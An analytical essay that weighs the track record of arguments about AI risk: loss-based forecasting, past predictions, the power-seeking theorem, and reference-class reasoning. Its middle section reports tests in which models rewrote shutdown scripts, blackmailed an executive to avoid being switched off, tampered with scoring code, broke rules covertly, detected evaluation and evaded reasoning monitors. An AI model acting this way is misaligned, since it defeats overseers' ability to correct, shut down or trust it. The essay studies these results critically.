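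Even a perfect theory of pretraining loss would not show what a finished AI system can do. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

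Ivanov measured this gap across the 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores on one capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of that pace could have occurred without any improvement in loss. The estimate plausibly ranges from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov doubts whether it applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

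Pretraining loss and measured capability have each improved faster without the other doing so. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, because of models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely improved for most of the preceding three years. When the loss then began to fall quickly, two broad indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long output, which a measure of single-token prediction would miss.

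A smooth fall in loss can also hide an abrupt gain in ability. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 11 per cent of the time, while one that gets each right 95 per cent of the time completes it about 60 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities arise in this way. Such a jump is predictable in principle, but only after working out which tokens the task requires and how accuracy on them relates to the average loss. When OpenAI published its record, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and that includes the people who had worried most about those abilities.

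### From loss to aims

An agent's aims are even harder to infer from its loss, because loss is an average and the choices that matter most may be rare. Suppose one token in a million determines whether an agent does something harmful. One model gives the safe token a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5. Their average losses differ by ln(0.99 / 0.5) / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000007. Even in a slow year, OpenAI's loss fell by about 30,000 times that amount.

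An experiment on language models shows that this happens in practice. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices made in that training. On ordinary test sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentences that tested whether they recognized, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A theory that predicted the ordinary score to within a percentage point would have been almost no help in predicting the other one.

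Theory can occasionally predict behaviour in detail. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli studied small image generators whose networks use only nearby pixels to produce each part of a picture and treat every part alike. From these two constraints they derived a formula for the images, which are patchworks of fragments from the training pictures. The formula typically accounted for about 90 per cent or more of the variation in the generators' output, image by image. It worked less well for generators that also used attention, a mechanism that modern language models rely on to combine distant parts of their input. The result shows that theorists can predict what a network produces, but image generators of this kind do not pursue goals, so it does not show that theorists can predict what an agent will try to achieve.

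Researchers have nevertheless drawn on the history of overfitting to debate what goals AI systems will learn. One argument for expecting deceptive AI is that many more possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training for the wrong reasons than for the right ones. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same kind of counting would predict hopeless overfitting, since most functions that fit a set of training examples give nonsense on new ones. Networks generalize anyway, because training does not choose among those functions at random. This is a strong objection to arguments that only count possible goals, but it does not show which goals training tends to produce. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, but that finding cannot settle the question until someone shows whether "do what people want" is simpler for a network than "do what earns reward".

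Simon and colleagues do not claim that learning mechanics could answer such a question alone, because they expect it to be too low-level to deal with meaning. They hope to combine it with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look inside trained networks for the parts that produce particular behaviour. Researchers can already identify some recognizable concepts and procedures in large models this way, but Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. To derive a prediction about an agent's goals from the equations of training, theorists would first need to define what it means for a network to have a goal, in terms of its weights and activations.

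## What arguments about advanced AI predicted and what has been observed

Even without a theory of how training produces goals, the arguments about advanced AI can earn trust if their defenders' predictions came true. Scoring those predictions takes judgement, because few were precise and some were much riskier than others.

### The route to powerful AI

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and gets better at doing so each time. Developers instead produced powerful systems by training neural networks with far more computing power. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed his miss to something close to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which says that people like to worry about the interesting part of a problem, but projects usually fail at a boring step before it. For example, a company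 that cannot hire programmers never has to worry about serving a million users. Yudkowsky had concentrated on his most powerful argument against Hanson's view that AI would improve slowly, and overlooked a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong. He said that in 2008, using 10,000 specialized chips on a problem was not a well-known way to make progress.

Yudkowsky added that he had always presented self-improvement as how an AI would go far beyond human ability, not how it would reach human ability in the first place. That claim remains open. Ngo argued more broadly that anyone who had learned in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI. Yudkowsky accepted that he could be wrong about other things in similar ways.

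Yudkowsky did better on another question in the same debate. Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields. Yudkowsky thought a general mechanism could cover many of them, and pointed out that the human brain has a visual cortex but no car-design cortex. GPT-3 turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued, and Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that it was evidence against Hanson's position. Yudkowsky's prediction was risky because a well-informed opponent had expected the opposite.

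Yudkowsky did not foresee how soon machines would handle language well. In 2010 he praised another commenter's quip that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". His colleague Rob Bensinger later admitted that neither of them had predicted that AI would have language skills like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it could match humans in general science. Others came closer. In 2021 Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, with something like an advance prediction of it, and Ngo recalled that the AI researcher Paul Christiano was already optimistic about language in 2018.

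In 2021, Yudkowsky made a prediction in passing that was specific enough to test, and it failed. He said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, "to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". Waymo was already selling driverless rides near Phoenix, so he presumably meant commercialized on a larger scale. By 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

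### Knowing what people want

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a dispute about whether language models' grasp of human values counts against earlier warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Barnett says MIRI's researchers thought it would be difficult both to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would and to make an AI care about that function. He argues that GPT-4 went a long way towards removing the first difficulty, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He does not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to be ignorant of what people value.

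Barnett supports this with statements from MIRI. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's order left out other things Mickey cared about.

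MIRI's defenders reply that making an AI care about human intentions was always the hard part. MIRI's 2017 research agenda partly supports them. It used contraception as an example to warn that a system smart enough to work out what its developers intended would not necessarily pursue it. The agenda also said that programmers could not plausibly write out human intentions in code, and suggested that machines might learn them from data instead, which is roughly what happened. Barnett is therefore right that a problem MIRI stressed was easier than it had suggested, but MIRI had also named the problem that remains. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late to help. If so, this is the same mistake as failing to foresee language models, and counting both would penalize MIRI twice.

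To show what models understand, the philosopher David Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, as an AI does in a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

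A model can describe the right conduct and still act differently. In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 on research-engineering tasks and found that it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such trick was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time. This is a small-scale example of what MIRI's defenders mean by an AI that knows but doesn't care. On another set of tasks, where o3 usually could not see how METR would score it, it cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

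### Mathematics before science

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed which kinds of intellectual work AI would master first. They called a method shallow if it relied on huge numbers of memorized patterns and fast search, and deep if it involved the general reasoning that lets people plan in unfamiliar situations. Ngo explicitly predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he thought this would take some new techniques. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he expected AI to surpass humans at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling short of AGI.

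Yudkowsky largely agreed about mathematics, which he considered shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as the game of Go. He did not rule out a shallow system that could prove the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. He was also "pretty fine" with the idea that, before the world ended, an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

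Mathematics did come first, as Ngo and Yudkowsky had predicted. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Few specialists had expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. But Ngo and Yudkowsky had predicted the order of events, not the date, and because they agreed on the order, the successful prediction favours neither of their views about danger.

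Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine that was very good at mathematics would also have goals in the real world. Ngo thought an AI could prove theorems at far beyond human level without having such goals. Yudkowsky replied that skills overlap more than they seem to. For example, training a system to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones. The models that now solve open problems are closely related to ones that write software and carry out errands, which fits Yudkowsky's point. But nobody has shown that learning to prove theorems gave these models goals of their own, so the evidence is also consistent with Ngo's view.

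Yudkowsky was more specific about science. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not begin to write "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct". He said mostly the same of GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He could not rule out that someone would find a way to get such papers out of shallow methods within five years, but said it would surprise him.

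He was right about GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, differed from the system he had pictured because OpenAI had also trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length. That November, OpenAI published cases in which GPT-5 had helped scientists, including one where it proposed a mechanism for an unexplained change in immune cells, but people chose the questions and checked the answers. The papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues in 2026 failed to satisfy expert reviewers. But if a new mathematical proof counts as a science paper, AI was producing correct proofs before Yudkowsky's five years were up. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, because the models had started solving important open problems in mathematics.

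Yudkowsky's forecast about science was also hard to refute. He said that if an AI did write good papers, he would ask whether it had learned something deep after all. He also would not have accepted publication as proof of good science, because he had little trust in peer review. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find a test whose result the two would predict differently.

Ngo and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that Ngo called a strong prediction. Ngo expected AI without general intelligence to become better at research than a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI would stall below that level. Today's models are well past it, so either Yudkowsky was wrong or they already have general intelligence in his sense. He gave no test for general intelligence, so we cannot tell from observation which is true.

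### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the verbal argument for instrumental convergence into mathematics. It used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

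Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Each of these four outcomes has a different reward, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. The agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown in most cases, because three of the four outcomes require it to stay on.

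Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the action that keeps more options open. In the follow-up paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in one of the original examples. The share can be much higher in richer environments. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

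The 2019 paper defines the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ measures how much the agent values the future, V*(s) is the most reward it can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it can only receive one state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3.

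The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can observe everything relevant about its world. It also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that agents learn. But that same year Turner argued elsewhere that reward shapes an agent's habits without necessarily becoming its goal, which makes theorems about reward maximizers less relevant to trained networks.

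Thorstad argues that neither this theorem nor the informal arguments show that agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve a goal, since agents usually care about several things. For example, Thorstad would find money very useful but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it. Agents that pursue some power may stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

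He adds that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, and that avoiding shutdown is most worrying in an AI that already intends harm. Keeping options open might even be a reason to preserve humanity. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that disempowered people would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that puts itself in the best position to achieve its goals is also no threat if those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

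These objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of disaster. But the theorem does show that shutdown avoidance can follow from the structure of a problem. An agent devoted to saving whales, for example, could have a reason to resist being switched off. This answers critics who thought people worried about self-preserving AI only because they imagined machines as human. The theorem does not predict how often a trained model will avoid shutdown.

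### Resistance and deception in tests

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models would avoid being shut down. They gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they requested another. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the script that would carry it out. When the instructions also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. In later experiments with other models, the rate reached 97 per cent in some conditions.

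Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. They told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always end it. A model that disables its off switch because it gives its task too much weight is still doing what Omohundro warned about, but if a one-sentence instruction can prevent this, the behaviour is much less robust than it would be in an ideal agent.

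In June 2025, Anthropic published a test that put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and any conflict with its assigned goal, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

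In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported tests for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions 13 per cent of the time. After OpenAI trained it to reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. Training can therefore suppress this behaviour, at least in tests.

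OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, included more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Alien or human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares regard such behaviour as evidence that AI has alien drives. Barnett and two colleagues think it looks distinctly human, because people also blackmail and cheat, and the chatbot Grok was imitating a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler". They add that harmful behaviour is rare in ordinary use. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them.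 But an AI that blackmailed people and had superhuman abilities would be dangerous even if its motives were human.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models behave strangely on exotic inputs such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to face inputs chosen to make it fail. But an AI that could reshape its surroundings might seek out extreme inputs itself, much as people invented desserts sweeter than anything their ancestors ate.

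Blackmail to avoid shutdown cannot settle the dispute, because instrumental convergence predicts it for both human and alien goals. Finding out whether models are imitating stories about rebellious machines would be more informative. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models give more misaligned answers, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. This supports the imitation explanation, although the models were small and the researchers measured answers to questions, not actions.

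Researchers can also examine whether a model believes a situation is real. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if it had only been playing a villain in an obviously fictional scenario. Runs in which a model voices suspicion may also differ from the others in other ways, so experiments that change the belief are more convincing. OpenAI and Apollo found that making models more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, while making them less aware increased them. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of such awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

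These results fit one of the riskier predictions in the literature. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well during testing and change once it was strong enough, and Hubinger and his co-authors described how training could produce such a system. In 2014 no AI could have reasoned about whether it was being tested. But both warnings concerned a system that behaves well to protect its long-term goals, while today's models may simply have learned that good behaviour scores well in tests.

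An experimenter could distinguish instrumental reasoning from imitation more directly by changing only whether the bad act would help the model. For example, the executive could still be having an affair, but the shutdown could already be irreversible. A model reasoning about how to survive would then have no reason to blackmail him, while a model imitating a thriller might do it anyway.

### How risky the predictions were

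The table scores the main predictions. The last column is a judgement about what informed people expected at the time.

| Prediction | Outcome so far | Rival expectation | Risk when made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement is the key route to rapid progress (2008) | Ordinary scaling came first | Hanson expected slower, broader progress | High |
| General methods will replace many specialized ones (2008) | Right | Hanson expected specialized training | High |
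| Machines will master language only near AGI (around 2010) | Wrong, unless today's models count as AGI | Amodei and Christiano later expected faster progress | Moderate |
| Specifying human values will be hard (2016–17) | Easier than MIRI suggested | Some critics thought common sense would be enough | Moderate |
| AI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized (2021) | Wrong | Nearly everyone disagreed | Very high |
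| Mathematics will fall before science (2021) | Right | Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed | Low to moderate |
| GPT-4 will not write sound science papers (2021) | Right | Most people agreed | Low |
| AI will exploit flaws in its objectives (2008 or earlier) | Right | Goodhart's law implies it | Low |
| AI will resist shutdown (2008) | Partly right, in tests | Critics called the idea a human projection | Moderate |
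| AI will behave better when it recognizes a test (2014–19) | Right in tests, but the motive is unclear | Few people had considered it | High |

Predictions about how AI systems behave have done better than predictions about how or when people would build them. But most of the correct ones give only a direction, so they would score low on Meehl's index. The list is also a biased sample, because it contains only claims that people still argue about. Yudkowsky alone has written about AI for more than twenty years, and nobody has collected and scored all his predictions.

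### Forecasts from trends

People who extrapolate trends have a more precise record because they predict quantities with dates. Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to expect whatever those leaders promised within six months to take between six and 18.

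| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

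Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how scores rise. When a score grows by a steady percentage, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a test that looks far from solved may be solved soon. He was even further off on mathematics, where he gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

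Some extrapolations were close to what happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

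Forecasters who extrapolated trends in AI correctly predicted the direction of change but usually underestimated its size. Their forecasts are still more useful than undated warnings to anyone who needs to know when AI will be able to do something. But their method requires a series of past measurements, and nobody has one for the goals of AI systems. Developers could give successive models the same test for blackmail or shutdown resistance and plot the results. However, if newer models also get better at recognizing the test, the rate of such behavior on the test could fall while their behavior elsewhere stayed the same.

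## Which track record fits arguments about AI

Any success rate for arguments about the goals of AI systems has to come from other cases. But each case belongs to many classes, and the rates in those classes can differ widely. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A car insurer faces it when a 20-year-old applicant drives only at weekends, since young drivers and weekend drivers may have different accident rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, if they want a reason for holding one degree of belief over another.

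Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether AI will drive humanity extinct is an individual case, so by this argument the tools cannot solve the problem there.

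### One question, many base rates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, they give a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The table shows the estimates over 50 years.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
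| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Near 0 to 59% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Species made extinct by a newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

Even within a class, the rate depends on where one draws the boundary. About half of all very large land animal species died out after humans reached them, which suggests a rate of 50 per cent. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over the great apes, the rate is about 6 per cent, and over some 450 primate species it is 0.1 per cent.

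The estimate from earlier inventions depends on a starting assumption, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Under the study's assumption, the estimated risk after n inventions without an extinction is 0.5 / (n + 1). Seven inventions give about 6 per cent and 81 give 0.6 per cent, so the estimate is higher if nuclear weapons count as one invention than if each type of bomb counts separately.

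The method of averaging matters even more. The ordinary average across all the classes is about 4 per cent. The geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the odds and taking a root, is about 0.03 per cent because very low estimates greatly reduce it.

Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Here, the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more reason they have to worry. That is useful to know, but it would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think none of the proposed classes fits.

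Freitas-Groff also points out that instrumental convergence should apply to any intelligent agent, so other species can provide a test. The results are mixed. Carlsmith, whom the study quotes, observed that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

### When an untested theory can borrow its field's success

These are base rates for disasters. Judging the arguments themselves requires a base rate for theories, and a reason to think it applies to an untested theory. Physicists have the same difficulty with string theory, a proposed account of all the forces of nature. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) describes three observations that can each make such a theory more credible: scientists have searched hard for alternatives and found none, similar theories in the field have tended to pass their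 tests, or the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. Each observation suggests that few possible theories fit the known facts, which makes it more likely that scientists have found the right one.

None of these counts for much alone. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that under weak assumptions a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability. But the search may have failed because the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a theory has no rivals. A failed search raises that chance to 83 per cent if searchers would miss existing rivals 20 per cent of the time, but only to 53 per cent if they would miss them 90 per cent of the time.

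The field's record helps distinguish these explanations, because scientists' lack of ingenuity cannot explain why their earlier theories kept passing tests. Dawid therefore thinks an untested theory can earn substantial trust only if experiments have confirmed other theories in its field. Even then, he says, such support has never been conclusive in any science. His best example is the Higgs boson, which nearly all particle physicists expected before 2012, though they trusted the general mechanism rather than any particular version of it.

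Naturalness, the principle that led physicists to expect new particles at the LHC, also had past successes. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts that these successes are real but denies that they support what this kind of defence needs.

Arguments about advanced AI do not meet Dawid's conditions well. Critics have already described alternatives to an AI that maximizes expected utility, including Thornley's agents with gaps in their preferences and Shah's expert systems that care about nothing. Defenders could make the weaker claim that their theory is the best available. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) says cautious scientists usually put it this way. Defenders would then have to rely on the field's record, and their riskiest predictions have failed about as often as they have succeeded. The mathematics of maximizing does describe the metabolism of bacteria, which could count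 as an unexpected explanation, but biologists arrived at that description without utility theory.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that scientists can tell how many alternatives remain. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that they have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence, and later found radically different ones that the same evidence supported equally well. Mechanics moved this way from Aristotle to Descartes, then to Newton, then to modern physics. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) replies that history does not show that a particular field has such alternatives, and that scientists may eventually gather evidence that it has none.

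That reply helps a mature science more than it helps theory about advanced AI. This theory is young, and it already had a surprise of this kind when developers took a route to powerful AI that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had emphasized. But a theory that scientists later replace can still predict well in conditions like those where they tested it, as Newton's law did for Neptune. Stanford's objection is therefore strongest against predictions about conditions far from any test.

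*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2003) offers a way to decide which track records apply to a new case. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so a chemist can safely conclude that all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject, not the form of the inference, justify an induction. Some elements are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

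To apply a field's track record to AI, we have to identify a fact about AI systems that makes them similar to what that field studies. The prediction of Neptune doesn't by itself show that theorists can predict AI, because "theory", like "wax" in the earlier example, covers different kinds of things.

### Matching the claims to other fields

Arguments about AI contain several kinds of claim, and no single field's track record fits them all. Some claims are about limits (what cannot happen) or directions, such as the claim that a capable agent tends to preserve its means of achieving its goals. Others are about defaults, such as the claim that training usually produces unintended aims. Others are about how large an effect will be or when it will happen.

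Among arguments about AI, claims about limits are the most similar to predictions in physics and mathematics. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, but we cannot use it to predict which engines people will build. Similarly, Hubinger and his co-authors argued that rewarding behaviour cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. This claim is about as secure as arithmetic, but we cannot use it to predict which goal a system will end up with.

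Claims about AI that predict the direction of an effect are best compared with optimality models in biology and the economics of incentives, which also start from an agent that is good at getting something. These fields have the best track record that could plausibly apply to arguments about AI. Wasps adjust their sex ratios in the predicted direction, and a toll reduces driving whatever commuters' tastes. The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues is similar because it applies to most possible rewards and doesn't require knowing which one the agent has.

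The match is imperfect because biologists and economists usually know roughly what their agents want and what they can do. Overlooking a single consideration can also make a theory predict the wrong direction of an effect, as overlooking guilt did for the parents in Haifa. Some of the models that resisted shutdown stopped resisting when one more sentence was added to their instructions.

Claims about what training produces by default are best compared with learning theory, which also concerns what gradient descent tends to produce in neural networks. Its record on such questions is poor. Theory suggested that large networks would overfit or get stuck in training, and they mostly did not. Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting is therefore a reason to distrust a pessimistic default based on counting possible goals. But the 100 copies of BERT agreed on ordinary sentences and disagreed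 widely on unusual ones, which makes an optimistic default doubtful too.

This comparison is weakest on measurement. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, which is how they discovered the theory had misled them. They have no agreed way to measure a network's aims, so a mistaken theory of aims could last much longer.

Forecasts of sizes and dates in AI most resemble forecasts of whole economies, which have usually been poor. The exceptions, such as the forecast for New York's toll, relied on detailed data. Forecasters of AI capabilities also have data, but nobody has comparable data for human extinction. Le Verrier's success is a poor comparison because he had a quantitative law and more than a century of measurements.

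### Mixing the records

Someone who thinks a claim partly resembles several classes can combine their success rates. If r is the success rate in a class and w is the weight that class deserves, the combined probability is

P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The table applies this to the claim that training will usually give advanced AI unintended aims. All its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these rates.

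| Class of past predictions | Weight | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of behaviour in agents with known goals | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| What training does by default | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Bold theories far from tested conditions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

Changing a class's success rate has a limited effect on the answer, because the change is multiplied by that class's weight. If the rate for defaults is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the answer ranges from 0.34 to 0.46. If the rate for bold theories is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3, the answer ranges from 0.37 to 0.48. Changing the weight on directions has a larger effect. If that weight is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, and the other two classes share the rest in the same proportion as before, the answer ranges from 0.29 to 0.63.

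The weights matter most here because the success rates differ so much. Reviewers could estimate the rates more precisely by counting more past predictions, as Nonacs did for foraging animals, but counting cannot show how closely an AI system resembles a wasp or a commuter. For that, they would need the kind of fact Norton asks for, such as evidence that a particular system pursues a stable goal across many situations.

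### Chains of premises

An argument for catastrophe usually depends on several claims all being true. If five premises are independent and each has a probability of 80 per cent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The premises of a long argument can therefore be unlikely to all be true, even if each one is probably true.

However, premises about AI are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that advanced systems will be agents with lasting goals, and that each premise has a probability of 95 per cent if they are and 35 per cent if they are not. Each premise still has an overall probability of 80 per cent, but the chance that all five are true rises to about 58 per cent. Other patterns of dependence could make that chance anything from zero to 80 per cent. The safe procedure is to estimate how likely each premise is if the earlier ones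 are true, then multiply those estimates.

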